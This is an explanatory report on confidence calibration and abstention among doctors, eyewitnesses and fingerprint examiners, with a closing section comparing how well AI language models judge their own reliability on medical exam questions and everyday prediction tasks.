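Doctors did best on heart attacks and deaths in intensive care, where hospital staff usually learn the outcome quickly. Someone with a sore throat goes home and gets better whatever the cause, so the doctor may never learn whether the diagnosis was right. This difference fits the evidence from forecasters about feedback, but the signs of a heart attack may also be easier to recognize than those of strep throat.

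Autopsies give a stricter check, though only on patients who died. *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies* (Podbregar, Voga and Krivec, 2001) compared autopsy findings for 126 patients in one intensive care unit with how certain their doctors had been of the diagnosis. The fullest figures are in a conference abstract on the same patients, *Diagnostic accuracy in the medical intensive care unit* (2001).

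| Certainty before death | Diagnosis fully correct | Fatal but potentially treatable error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.3% | 8.7% |
| Minor uncertainty | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| Major uncertainty | 34.2% | 10.5% |

Podbregar and colleagues concluded that no level of certainty could predict what the autopsy would find. That seems too strong for the middle column, where the percentages correspond to about 35 of 58, 12 of 30 and 13 of 38 patients. A standard chi-squared test of fully correct diagnoses against all others gives a p-value of about 0.03, so certainty probably did help predict whether a diagnosis was completely right. Errors that might have led to a death occurred at nearly the same rate at every level of certainty, but there were only 12 of them, too few to rule out a real difference.

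The sample also makes the doctors look worse than they were. Most of the unit's 1,331 patients survived, and fewer than half of those who died had an autopsy. Autopsies were more common when doctors had been unsure. And a diagnosis did not count as fully correct if the autopsy found any new active disease, even one that would not have changed treatment.

### Do difficult cases exaggerate overconfidence?

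The cases in these experiments were harder than most cases a doctor sees. According to Today's Hospitalist, Friedman's case descriptions often left out the biopsy or scan that would have settled the diagnosis. In ordinary practice, at least 1 in 20 outpatients has a missed, delayed or incorrect diagnosis each year, according to estimates in *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine* (Bhise, Rajan and colleagues, 2017). That rate is per patient rather than per diagnosis, but it is far below an error rate of one half.

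*Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* tracked residents' decisions in 55 real hospital cases. Their final diagnoses agreed with the senior physician's in 51 cases (93%). Agreement is weaker evidence of a correct diagnosis than an autopsy, since both doctors can be wrong. But the residents could use tests that writers of difficult cases often leave out.

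Most people are overconfident when tested on questions chosen to be hard. Plous, in *Overconfidence*, describes experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which overconfidence was greatest when people did little better than chance. It shrank as accuracy rose, and above 80% accuracy people often became underconfident. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019), medical students showed a similar pattern when diagnosing skin conditions from pictures. They were 69% accurate and 68% confident on the six easier pictures, but 20% accurate and 56% confident on the six harder ones. The researchers sorted the pictures by how well these same students had done, which by itself tends to put the most misleading pictures in the "hard" group.

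On easier questions, doctors can even seem too modest. In *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, a national survey of anaesthesiology residents, 80.9% of answers were right but residents marked only 64.2% as confident. The paper's term for this is underconfidence, although someone who is 75% sure might reasonably not claim to be confident. The residents' confidence had good resolution, since they were right on 90.8% of the answers they were confident about and 63.3% of the rest. Giving only the confident answers would have cut their error rate from 19% to 9% while answering 64% of the questions. The less confident answers were still worth giving at a penalty of 1, but not at a penalty of 3.

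Average overconfidence in hard written cases is therefore a poor guide to how overconfident doctors are in ordinary practice. The choice of cases explains less of Meyer's other result, that physicians' confidence hardly differed between easier and harder cases. Four cases are too few to say how general this is, and in other experiments confidence differed more between right and wrong diagnoses. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, residents were clearly more confident in their right diagnoses than in their wrong ones, and also reached them faster.

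### Deferring without saying "I don't know"

Doctors seldom say "I don't know" outright. The anaesthesiology residents chose that option for only 4.4% of their answers, though 19% were not right. In practice, doctors have many other ways to abstain. Bhise and colleagues list taking a more detailed history, ordering tests, referring the patient, arranging an early follow-up, admitting the patient, trying a treatment, and waiting to see how the illness develops. Waiting is also a form of deferral, because the same doctor can decide later, when the symptoms may be clearer.

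Doctors also abstain through what they write. *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians* (Chen, Nagendran and colleagues, 2021) examined 850 admission forms from the Royal London Hospital. On 420 of them the doctor entered a single diagnosis, and 74% of those entries included no expression of doubt. But a fifth of the single diagnoses named only a symptom, such as "chest pain", a physical sign or a laboratory result, which left the cause open. On the other 430 forms the doctor listed several diagnoses, and 80% of those entries included an expression of uncertainty. Chen and colleagues could not link the forms to the patients' final diagnoses, so they could not tell whether the doctors were unsure about the patients they misdiagnosed.

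Laboratory studies suggest that people can choose fairly well which questions to decline. Fraundorf and colleagues describe experiments in which participants first answered general knowledge questions, losing money for mistakes but free to withhold answers. The participants then had to answer every question, and were much less likely to be right on the ones they had first declined. But people followed their confidence less closely when deciding whether to ask for help, and sometimes didn't ask even when they were very unsure.

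Deferring to a test can make sense even when the disease is unlikely. In breast screening, a radiologist who sees something suspicious on a mammogram recalls the woman for further examination instead of making a diagnosis. Suppose a radiologist recalls 100 of 1,000 women. Five of those recalled have cancer, as does one of the other 900. The 100 recalls include 95 false alarms but help to find five of the six cancers. Recalling only the 50 most suspicious cases would avoid about half of the false alarms but might miss another cancer.

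Christensen-Szalanski found in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* that most physicians appeared to have a cut-off probability above which they acted as though a patient had pneumonia, but the cut-off varied widely among physicians. Two doctors who agree about the chance of pneumonia may therefore treat the same patient differently.

### Feedback and reflection

Doctors often get no feedback on a wrong diagnosis, and the feedback they do get can be lopsided. A doctor who X-rays only the patients most likely to have pneumonia will learn about some false alarms, but not about missed cases among patients sent home without an X-ray.

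Experiments that supplied the missing feedback had mixed results. Nederhand and colleagues showed some participants the correct diagnosis after each of three practice cases. These participants were then better calibrated on three new cases than those who had not seen it, but the cases were easy. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues tested the idea on harder cases in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (2021). They randomly assigned 69 general-practice residents to diagnose 12 cases with or without seeing the correct diagnosis after each. Both groups were right on a little over 40% of the cases, and feedback did not significantly improve calibration.

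Residents who received feedback were less confident in their correct diagnoses, averaging 5.9 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 6.5 in the other group. Confidence in wrong diagnoses hardly differed, so the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was 0.8 points with feedback and 1.2 without it. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that seeing their mistakes may have made these residents more cautious about everything. They offer a similar explanation for the earlier success. If nearly all the cases are easy, someone can become better calibrated just by learning to always report high confidence, without getting better at spotting mistakes.

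Feedback worked better for reading chest X-rays. Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 125 Dutch interns to one of three groups for 20 practice X-rays (*Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*). One group received no feedback, another learned whether each answer was right, and the third also received an explanation. All the interns then diagnosed 10 new X-rays without feedback.

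| | No feedback | Right or wrong | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Average confidence (0–10) | 5.7 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Fit between confidence and accuracy (R²) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Both kinds of feedback brought average confidence closer to accuracy, but mainly because the interns became better at reading X-rays. Even with explanations, confidence accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in accuracy. Feedback made no difference to calibration on the difficult X-rays, although the test contained only two of them.

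Other researchers have asked people to reconsider a diagnosis before committing to it. In Costa Filho and colleagues' study, 33 students spent three and a half minutes on each picture listing evidence for and against their first diagnosis, then did the same for two alternatives. Another 28 looked for medical terms in a crossword instead. The students who reflected ended with 49.7% accuracy, compared with 38.4% for the crossword group, but they had started about 5 points ahead, so reflection accounts for only part of that gap. They were overconfident by 15 points and the crossword group by 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the harder pictures, both groups were overconfident by about 36 points.

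In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, reflection did not improve accuracy. Students abandoned right answers about as often as they corrected wrong ones, and their confidence barely changed.

### Pressure to defer and pressure to sound sure

How often doctors defer also depends on what happens to them if they do. Costa Filho and colleagues note that diagnostic errors are the leading cause of paid malpractice claims. That gives doctors a reason to order another scan even when it is unlikely to find anything, because a test on record is easier to defend than a judgement. Fear of lawsuits can also discourage checking. HospiMedica's *Autopsies of ICU Deaths Show Missed Diagnoses* (2004) lists fear of legal action over misdiagnosis, families' reluctance and doubts about the usefulness of autopsies among the reasons autopsy rates have fallen.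 The French study it reports found major discrepancies between the autopsy and the clinical diagnosis in 31.7% of patients.

A doctor with a full waiting room may accept the first plausible diagnosis, or may order a test because that is quicker than a longer conversation. Asking a colleague also takes time, and Fraundorf and colleagues note that people may think less of someone who asks for help. Hospitals add other pressures. Chen and colleagues cite research in which staff worried that guidance on avoiding admissions was affecting their decisions. Bhise and colleagues describe recommendations to contain the rising costs of testing, which give doctors a reason to test less even when they are unsure.

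Patients who want a name for their illness may encourage a doctor to sound certain, while those who want nothing missed may encourage another referral. Medical training can favour certainty too, and Scientific American describes "sticking to your guns" as an ingrained part of it. But eleven patients who volunteered through a heart-rhythm charity to meet Chen's team agreed that recording low certainty could help identify difficult cases and encourage doctors to work together. People who volunteer to discuss medical uncertainty may be unusually comfortable with it, and someone waiting in an emergency department with chest pain might prefer a firm answer.

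## How do eyewitnesses and fingerprint examiners trade errors against non-answers?

People who are allowed to withhold answers make fewer mistakes, but they also withhold some correct ones. A witness can say "I don't remember", and a fingerprint examiner can call a comparison inconclusive. Psychologists have measured this trade-off in the laboratory, and large tests of fingerprint examiners give the clearest record of how experts make it in their own work.

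### Deciding what to report

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, grade a memory report in two ways. Quantity is the share of all the items asked about that the person reports correctly, and accuracy is the share of the reported items that are right. If a witness names three of the five people present at a crime, the report has 60% quantity and 100% accuracy. Also naming someone who wasn't there leaves quantity at 60% but lowers accuracy to 75%. Accuracy is therefore 100% minus the error rate on answered questions, and quantity is coverage multiplied by accuracy.

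In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, a person retrieves the best answer they can find and estimates the probability that it is right, a step called monitoring. They give the answer only if this probability meets a confidence threshold, called the report criterion. The ideal threshold depends on the payoffs for right and wrong answers, and is c/(1 + c) for an error penalty of c.

To test the model, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students at the University of Haifa 60 general-knowledge questions. Some students had to recall the answers, and others chose from five options. In the first round, they had to answer every question and state their confidence. They then retook the test and could skip questions. A right answer earned one shekel, and a wrong one cost one shekel for some students and ten for others.

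| | Had to answer | Free to skip, penalty 1 | Free to skip, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: coverage | 100% | 50% | 43% |
| Recall: accuracy | 46.7% | 76.4% | 88.1% |
| Recall: quantity | 46.7% | 38.0% | 38.5% |
| Five options: coverage | 100% | 55% | 47% |
| Five options: accuracy | 63.5% | 84.4% | 91.1% |
| Five options: quantity | 63.5% | 47.3% | 43.6% |

The heavier penalty does not seem to have lowered the recall group's quantity score, but the students who faced it happened to know more at the start. After adjusting for this difference across both kinds of test, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the heavier penalty raised accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7% and lowered quantity from 44.6% to 39.1%.

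As accuracy rose, people also lost more right answers for the same improvement. On the adjusted figures, letting people skip questions improved recall accuracy by 64% but lost 19% of the right answers. Raising the penalty to 10 improved accuracy by only another 12% and lost another 10% of them. People first drop mostly wild guesses, and the answers they drop later are more often right.

Students set a higher criterion when the penalty was heavier, but the difference was too small. The criterion averaged about 0.61 with a penalty of 1 and 0.84 with a penalty of 10, while the ideal values were 0.50 and 0.91. In the recall group with the heavier penalty, the averages imply about 23 right answers and 3 wrong ones per student, a loss of about 8 shekels. But Koriat and Goldsmith had promised that nobody would have to pay for a loss. A mistake could therefore cost a student less than the stated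 ten shekels, which may be why these students answered questions they should have skipped.

A second experiment tested what happens when confidence has little resolution. Thirty students answered ordinary questions mixed with "deceptive" ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. When they had to answer everything, the students were right on 11.8% of the deceptive questions and 11.2% of a set of ordinary questions matched for difficulty. When they could skip questions and the penalty for a wrong answer was 1, accuracy on the questions they answered rose to 63% for the ordinary set but only to 21% for the deceptive one, well below the 50% needed to break even. The students did worse on the deceptive questions because they were as sure of many wrong answers as of right ones, not because they lowered their criterion for answering, which was about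 the same for both kinds of question.

### Confidence at the line-up

An eyewitness can confidently remember the wrong face. In a police line-up, the suspect appears among "fillers", people the police know are innocent. The witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler or pick nobody. Picking a filler is a known mistake. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (Quigley-McBride and Blackall, 2025) reports that about a third of real witnesses make it, even when the police follow recommended procedures. When a witness picks the suspect, nobody can yet tell whether the choice is right, so it matters whether the witness's confidence is a useful guide to accuracy.

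American courts have increasingly accepted that it is not. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argued that this view reflects badly run line-ups. They set out five "pristine" conditions:

- The line-up contains only one suspect.
- The suspect does not stand out from the fillers.
- The police warn the witness that the offender may not be there.
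- The officer running the line-up doesn't know which person is the suspect, and so can't give hints.
- The witness states their confidence at once, before anyone comments on the choice.

Wixted and Wells concluded that staged-crime experiments and police field studies consistently show that adults' confidence under such conditions is strongly related to their accuracy. They found that high-confidence identifications of suspects were "remarkably accurate" and that low-confidence ones were prone to error.

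Field researchers usually can't check whether a real suspect is guilty, but they can roughly estimate witnesses' accuracy from how often they pick fillers. Suppose witnesses at fair six-person line-ups make 100 high-confidence picks, 90 of suspects and 10 of fillers. Because the line-ups are fair, a witness is no more likely to pick an innocent suspect than to pick any one of the five fillers. Researchers would therefore expect at most about two picks of innocent suspects, so at least about 98% of the suspect picks would be right. If 100 low-confidence picks were split evenly between suspects and fillers, up to 10 of the 50 suspect picks could be wrong, for an accuracy as low as 80%.

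The same arithmetic shows why the line-up must be fair. If the witness described a man with a beard and only the suspect has one, an innocent suspect may attract nearly all the mistaken picks. Few filler picks would then be left to reveal the problem, and the witness might feel very sure. Wixted and Wells accept that unfair line-ups seriously compromise even high-confidence identifications, and that their conclusions don't yet apply where police haven't reformed their procedures.

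Other psychologists disagreed about how far the finding extends. The Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find* describes two commentaries. Loftus and Greenspan called the findings important but pointed out that many real identifications do not take place in pristine conditions. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund used Wixted and Wells's analyses to argue that confidence can indicate accuracy even when conditions are not pristine. In their view, a jury may learn more from the witness's confidence than from whether the line-up was pristine.

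Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) object in *Convicting with confidence* to what they call the "confidence trumps all" message. They cite research in which people with poor face recognition were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. Children under 11 tend to be overconfident in mistaken identifications, and confidence is also less informative in witnesses aged 40 or over. A perfectly run line-up can't correct for these differences.

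A fair line-up also cannot undo the effects of what happened before it. A shop clerk who sees a man's photograph in a newspaper report of a similar assault may later pick him from the line-up because his face is familiar. Berkowitz and colleagues examined 703 exonerations in which a mistaken witness had contributed to the conviction. In 321 of them, an eyewitness's memory had first made the innocent person a suspect, for example through a description or a chance sighting in the street. For some of these witnesses, the line-up was probably not the first test of their memory.

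Berkowitz and colleagues agree with Wixted and co-authors that an unsure first identification may be a serious warning. They disagree about how often a witness who is very sure at the outset is wrong. Wixted and co-authors have written that such errors appear to be rare, while Berkowitz and colleagues reply that no database records how many arrests or trials rely on eyewitnesses, or how sure those witnesses were.

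### From the line-up to the trial

A witness's confidence often grows after the line-up. Berkowitz and colleagues give the example of Jennifer Thompson, whose mistaken identification helped convict Ronald Cotton and who was less sure at first than she later became. After choosing someone, a witness may learn that the police already suspected that person, see the face again in the news and rehearse the story with lawyers. Each of these can make the choice feel better supported without adding to what the witness saw at the crime. At the trial, a lawyer asks the witness to point out the culprit while the defendant sits in the room.

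Suppose witnesses are calibrated at the line-up, so about 60% of those who say they are 60% sure are right. If those witnesses say at the trial that they are 95% sure, about 60% of them are still right, but a jury that heard only the later figure would put the chance of a mistake at 5% instead of 40%. Confidence can also lose its resolution, because witnesses who were sure at the line-up and witnesses who were unsure may all say at the trial that they are certain.

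It is hard to establish how often this happened in known wrongful convictions. Garrett reviewed the first 250 DNA exonerations in the United States. Eyewitnesses were mistaken in 190 of them, and he obtained trial records for 161 of those. In 34 of the 161 (21%), witnesses testified that they had been unsure at first. In 64, they had initially picked a filler, another suspect or nobody, and in 15 they had said they never saw the culprit's face. In all, 91 cases (57%) had at least one of these problems, and some had more than one.

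Wixted testified at a 2019 trial that the witnesses in all 91 cases had made clear on the first test that they were not confident. Berkowitz and colleagues object that the trial records contain what witnesses later remembered, and that only four of the 161 cases had a recording of the whole identification procedure. A witness who first picked a filler or nobody had not confidently identified the defendant, so the 91 cases do suggest that early warnings were common. The other 70 cases don't show whether the witness was confident at the first test. Exonerations also leave out witnesses who were right, so they can't show how often a confident witness is wrong.

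### What fingerprint examiners do with difficult prints

Fingerprint examiners compare a latent print, left by accident at a crime scene, with a clear print from a known person. An examiner who thinks the latent print is too poor to use declares it of "no value" and stops. Otherwise the examiner reports an identification (the same finger made both prints), an exclusion (different fingers made them) or an inconclusive result. "No value" and "inconclusive" are both abstentions, but examiners decide that a print has "no value" before seeing the known print.

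*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) describes the most recent large test of fingerprint examiners, which took place in 2022. The researchers assigned each of 156 working examiners 100 pairs of prints, 20 from the same finger and 80 from different fingers, without telling them the proportions. The known prints came from searches of the FBI's fingerprint database, so even prints from different fingers often looked similar. The examiners gave 14,224 responses.

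| | Same finger | Different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% (right) | 0.2% (wrong) |
| Exclusion | 4.2% (wrong) | 69.8% (right) |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| No value | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| All abstentions | 33.3% | 30.1% |
| Error rate on answered pairs | 6.3% | 0.3% |

To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, count 2,830 responses to same-finger pairs and 11,394 to different-finger pairs. When the rates for the two kinds of pair are weighted by these counts, examiners declined 31% of the comparisons, and 1.4% of their conclusions were wrong. This error rate is low partly because most pairs came from different fingers, on which examiners rarely err. With equal numbers of the two kinds of pair, it would have been 3.2%.

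One examiner made most of the false identifications. There were about 23 in total, judging by the rounded percentage, so the other 155 examiners probably made about a dozen at most between them. The 0.2% average is therefore higher than the 
typical rate among examiners in the study, though lower than the worst examiner's.

A similar test from 2011 had more abstentions on same-finger pairs and more errors. In Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs from a pool of 744. The 2011 figures below use the counts and error rates in Luby and Kadane (2025), *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*.

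| | 2011 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Same finger: abstentions | 62.7% | 33.3% |
| Same finger: error rate on answered pairs | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| Different fingers: abstentions | 28.7% | 30.1% |
| Different fingers: error rate on answered pairs | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The 2011 examiners abstained more and also made more mistakes. A stricter threshold alone would have reduced their mistakes, so either the prints were harder or the examiners were less able. Harder prints explain at least some of the difference, because Ulery and colleagues deliberately included poor ones, especially among the same-finger pairs.

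In both years, examiners made far more false exclusions than false identifications. In 2011 they also reached the right conclusion more often on different-finger pairs than on same-finger pairs. Ulery and colleagues suggest that much of this gap in correct conclusions may exist because an exclusion usually requires less information than an identification, the same-finger pairs included more poor prints, and examiners regard a false identification as the more serious mistake. This last reason resembles the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* finds the same preference for avoiding false identifications across all the studies it covers.

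Examiners may not realise how often they exclude wrongly. In the 2011 test, 85% of them made at least one false exclusion, yet 65% said they were not aware of ever having made one since their training. Many laboratories don't have a second examiner check exclusions, so examiners seldom learn of these errors. Their difficulty ratings predicted which exclusions were right, but examiners rated 13 of 450 false exclusions as very easy or obvious.

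A second examiner would catch many of these mistakes. Examiners in the 2011 study wrongly excluded 5.3% of all same-finger pairs. If errors were independent, two examiners would both wrongly exclude about 0.3% of pairs. Ulery and colleagues put the figure higher, at an estimated 0.85%, because a distorted print that misleads one examiner is likely to mislead another. No two examiners made the same false identification in either study, which suggests that a second opinion would be even more effective against false identifications. The second examiner has to work without knowing what the first decided.

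### Is an inconclusive result an error?

Researchers disagree about how to count inconclusive results, and the choice can change an error rate more than the examiners' actual mistakes do. For the same-finger pairs in 2022, leaving out prints of no value, the four common methods give:

- **Counted as correct:** 4.2 / (62.6 + 17.5 + 4.2) = 5.0%
- **Left out:** 4.2 / (62.6 + 4.2) = 6.3%
- **Counted as half an error:** (4.2 + 8.75) / (62.6 + 17.5 + 4.2) = 15.4%
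- **Counted as an error:** (4.2 + 17.5) / (62.6 + 17.5 + 4.2) = 25.7%

The next table applies these methods to both studies.

| Inconclusive results | Same finger, 2022 | Different fingers, 2022 | Same finger, 2011 | Different fingers, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 5.0% | 0.2% | 7.5% | 0.1% |
| Left out | 6.3% | 0.3% | 14.2% | 0.2% |
| Half an error | 15.4% | 8.0% | 31% | 11% |
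| Counted as an error | 25.7% | 15.8% | 55% | 21% |

Luby and Kadane give 37% and 14% for half errors in 2011, apparently because they included prints of no value in that calculation but not in the others.

Researchers usually calculate error rates in these tests by dividing errors by all comparisons, including inconclusive ones. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, argues that this treats an inconclusive result as a correct answer. In a test of handwriting examiners, 114 of 3,713 decisions on samples from different writers were false matches, a rate of 3.1%. Excluding inconclusive decisions leaves 3,166 and raises the rate to 3.6%. The researchers who ran the test replied in Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), *Reply to Kukucka*, that inconclusive decisions count as neither errors nor correct answers, because they don't add to the rate of correct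 conclusions. They also point out that they had reported the rate Kukucka prefers, among many others.

Others consider an inconclusive result a potential error, since the two prints came from either the same finger or different ones. An examiner who calls a clear match inconclusive has failed at the task, even without accusing anybody. But some prints are so smudged that no one could reach a sound conclusion, and examiners are right to call those inconclusive.

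Three of the four methods of counting inconclusive results set a confidence threshold for answering. Counting an inconclusive as half an error gives it half the credit of a correct conclusion, which puts the threshold at 50%. Counting it as correct puts the threshold at 100%, and an examiner who found every pair inconclusive would have a perfect record. Counting it as an error puts the threshold at zero, as in tests that give no credit for "I don't know". The fourth method leaves inconclusive results out and gives the error rate on answered questions. An examiner can improve that rate by answering only the easiest pairs, so it is informative only alongside coverage, the share of pairs answered.

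A study of bullet comparisons shows how misleading an error rate can be, depending on how inconclusive results are counted. The FBI doesn't let its firearms examiners exclude a gun based on fine marks alone unless they have a gun of the same make and model, and other laboratories may have similar rules. Luby and Kadane looked separately at the examiners in the study who never made such exclusions. When two bullets came from different guns, these examiners could only abstain or make a false identification. Their error rate on these comparisons was 0.4% with inconclusive results counted as correct and 100% with them left out. If they were following a laboratory rule, they abstained because of policy rather than doubt.

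Luby and Kadane propose judging inconclusive results by which examiners give them and on which pairs. Suppose eight examiners each compare the same four pairs, and a quarter of the results are inconclusive. If all eight examiners call the same pair inconclusive, that pair is probably too poor to use. If two examiners call every pair inconclusive and the other six never do, the cause is the examiners. Luby and Kadane measure how much the rate of inconclusive results varies between examiners and between items, then treat the examiners' share of that variation as the proportion of inconclusive results that might be errors. For the 2011 fingerprints, they attribute 6.5% of inconclusive results on same-finger pairs and 15.5% on different-finger pairs to the examiners. For bullets from different guns, the figure is 74% among examiners who made exclusions.

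But agreement among examiners doesn't prove that abstaining was right. If every examiner is too cautious about the same kind of print, this method will wrongly attribute their abstentions to the print. The 2011 results suggest that some abstentions were needless, but that few went against a clear majority. In 23% of decisions on same-finger pairs, the examiner failed to make an identification that at least one other examiner made correctly. The figure was only 4.8% for identifications that most of the other examiners made.

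A jury shouldn't assume that an inconclusive result is neutral. In 2011, examiners were 2.2 times as likely to abstain on a same-finger pair as on a different-finger pair, so an abstention was weak evidence of a match. In 2022, the two rates were nearly equal, so an abstention gave almost no evidence about the source of the print.

### Why these rates don't reveal the threshold

The 31% abstention rate and 1.4% error rate don't show how sure examiners want to be before they answer, because the error rate is an average over all the answers and the threshold depends on the least certain ones. Suppose two calibrated examiners each compare 100 pairs.

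| | Examiner A | Examiner B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs answered | 60 at 99.5% confidence, 10 at 92% | 70 at 98.4% |
| Pairs declined | 30 at 60% | 30 at 95% |
| Expected errors | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A and B have the same coverage and error rates, but A's threshold is between 60% and 92%, while B's is between 95% and 98.4%. A therefore acts as though a mistake is at most 11.5 times as bad as a right answer is good, and B as though it is at least 19 times as bad.

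Real examiners differ in ability as well as caution. In 2011, Ulery and colleagues found that individual examiners reached a conclusion on anywhere from 15% to 64% of same-finger pairs, although part of this spread was chance. They note that a high rate could mean greater skill or greater tolerance of risk. Certified examiners reached more conclusions than uncertified ones without being significantly less accurate, which points to skill in their case.

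The 2011 test offers one clue about the threshold for identifications. Some examiners marked inconclusive results as "close", meaning the prints had matching features but not enough of them. Of these pairs, 80.6% came from the same finger, compared with 99.8% of the pairs that examiners identified. If we treat these averages as rough limits, the threshold for an identification was between 80.6% and 99.8%, which corresponds to an error penalty of anywhere from about 4 to about 500. Exclusions must have had a separate threshold, probably a lower one, since about 11% of exclusions were wrong when the latent print was good enough for an identification.

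Koriat and Goldsmith could estimate their students' thresholds because the students stated their confidence in every answer, including those they later withheld. Researchers testing fingerprint examiners could do the same by asking for a probability and a best guess on every pair the examiners declined.

In *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts*, Aggadi, Coon and Busey (2025) showed 56 examiners 14 borderline pairs of prints, each pair from the same finger, and two latent prints that they uncovered in 13 steps. Examiners who declared an identification sooner required less detail. Those who reported more stress, or a stronger need for definite answers, made more identifications. The study ranks examiners by how readily they identify, but it doesn't show what probability any of them requires. Because every pair was a true match, it also can't show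 whether the readier examiners would have made more false identifications.

People may also set a different threshold in a test than in a real case, where a mistake could send someone to prison. Firearms examiners in Houston knew that their ordinary work might include test cases, and they sometimes recognised them. Undark (2026) reports that their results changed when they recognised a test case.

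## Do AI systems judge their own reliability better than people do?

AI systems judge their own reliability about as well as ordinary people do, and sometimes a little better. Fewer studies compare them with experts. In forecasting, AI systems and professionals have answered the same questions since 2024, and by 2026 the best AI systems scored about as well as the professionals. In medicine, researchers have measured AI models' confidence in their answers, but the main studies did not ask doctors to rate their own confidence on the same questions.

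### Two ways to read a model's confidence

A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next word or word piece, and researchers can use those probabilities to measure its confidence. If a model answering a multiple-choice question gives "B" a probability of 0.9, its confidence in B is 90%. For open questions, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes a method in which the model answers and then judges whether its answer is true. The probability it gives to "true" is its confidence. Researchers can also ask the model how sure it is, as they do with people.

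A model's stated confidence and its word probabilities can give very different results. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on about 2,500 questions from the US medical licensing exam. All nine usually stated confidence above 80%, whether their answers were right or wrong. The study measured resolution by the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the area was 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.87 for word probabilities. For the older GPT-3.5, the figures were 0.52 and 0.70, so its stated confidence was barely better than chance (0.50) at separating right answers from wrong ones.

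The next table shows the effect of this difference if GPT-4o gave only the answers that scored above the best cut-off for each measure. The results look slightly better than they would on new questions, because the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same questions they tested them on.

| GPT-4o answers | Coverage | Error rate on answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Every question | 100% | 11% |
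| Above the cut-off for stated confidence | 62% | 5% |
| Above the cut-off for word probability | 72% | 2% |

Word probabilities have drawbacks too. Some companies don't release them, which is why Bentegeac and colleagues could not test Claude or Gemini. The probabilities also depend on wording, so a model that divides its probability between "shingles" and "herpes zoster" may look unsure, although both name the same disease. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that training on human feedback made GPT-4's probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because such training tends to reward confident replies.

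Researchers can measure the probabilities a model assigns to words but can't do the same for a person, so comparisons with people use stated confidence. This may understate how well some models can judge their own reliability.

### Football games, Oscars and sketches

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison with ordinary people. In the first of its five studies, 502 people predicted the results of a week's American football games and estimated how many of their predictions would be right. Their estimates were off by an average of 15.7 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 11.2 for Google's Bard. As a group, people looked well calibrated because the overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. On average, they estimated that 58.7% of their predictions would be right, and 60.6% were.

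Luck accounts for much of these errors. Someone who knew that each of 15 predictions had a 60% chance of being right would still misjudge the share they got right by about 10 percentage points on average, so neither chatbot could have done much better. But the researchers ran each chatbot only once a week for nine or ten weeks, so the difference between Bard and the human participants could be due to chance.

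The other studies used questions about Oscar winners, a game of guessing what sketches showed, trivia questions, and questions about life at an unnamed university. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, in people's and models' estimates of their own scores. Where they made more than one estimate, the table uses the one made after the task.

| Task | People | ChatGPT | Bard or Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
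|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football games | 15.7 | 9.4 | 11.2 | – | – |
| Oscar winners | 18.4 | 14.4 | 8.9 | – | – |
| Sketches | 11.8 | 18.4 | 67.4 | – | – |
| Trivia | 16.9 | 15.5 | 30.2 | 6.5 | 9.4 |
| University life | 14.3 | 22.1 | 11.9 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

Anthropic's two Claude models did better than people in both studies that included them, while ChatGPT and Gemini had mixed results. Cash and colleagues compared models with people 24 times, counting estimates made before and after the tasks. The models were better calibrated than people in 13 comparisons, equal in 4 and worse in 7.

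Models often failed to improve their score estimates after doing the task. In the last three studies, people and models estimated their scores once after a few practice items and again at the end. Nobody told them which answers were right, but people could notice how hard they found the task. On the sketches, the average error in people's estimates fell from 2.95 out of 20 to 2.36, while ChatGPT's rose from 1.47 to 3.67. Gemini recognised only about one of the 20 sketches, but it had predicted 10 beforehand and estimated 14 afterwards.

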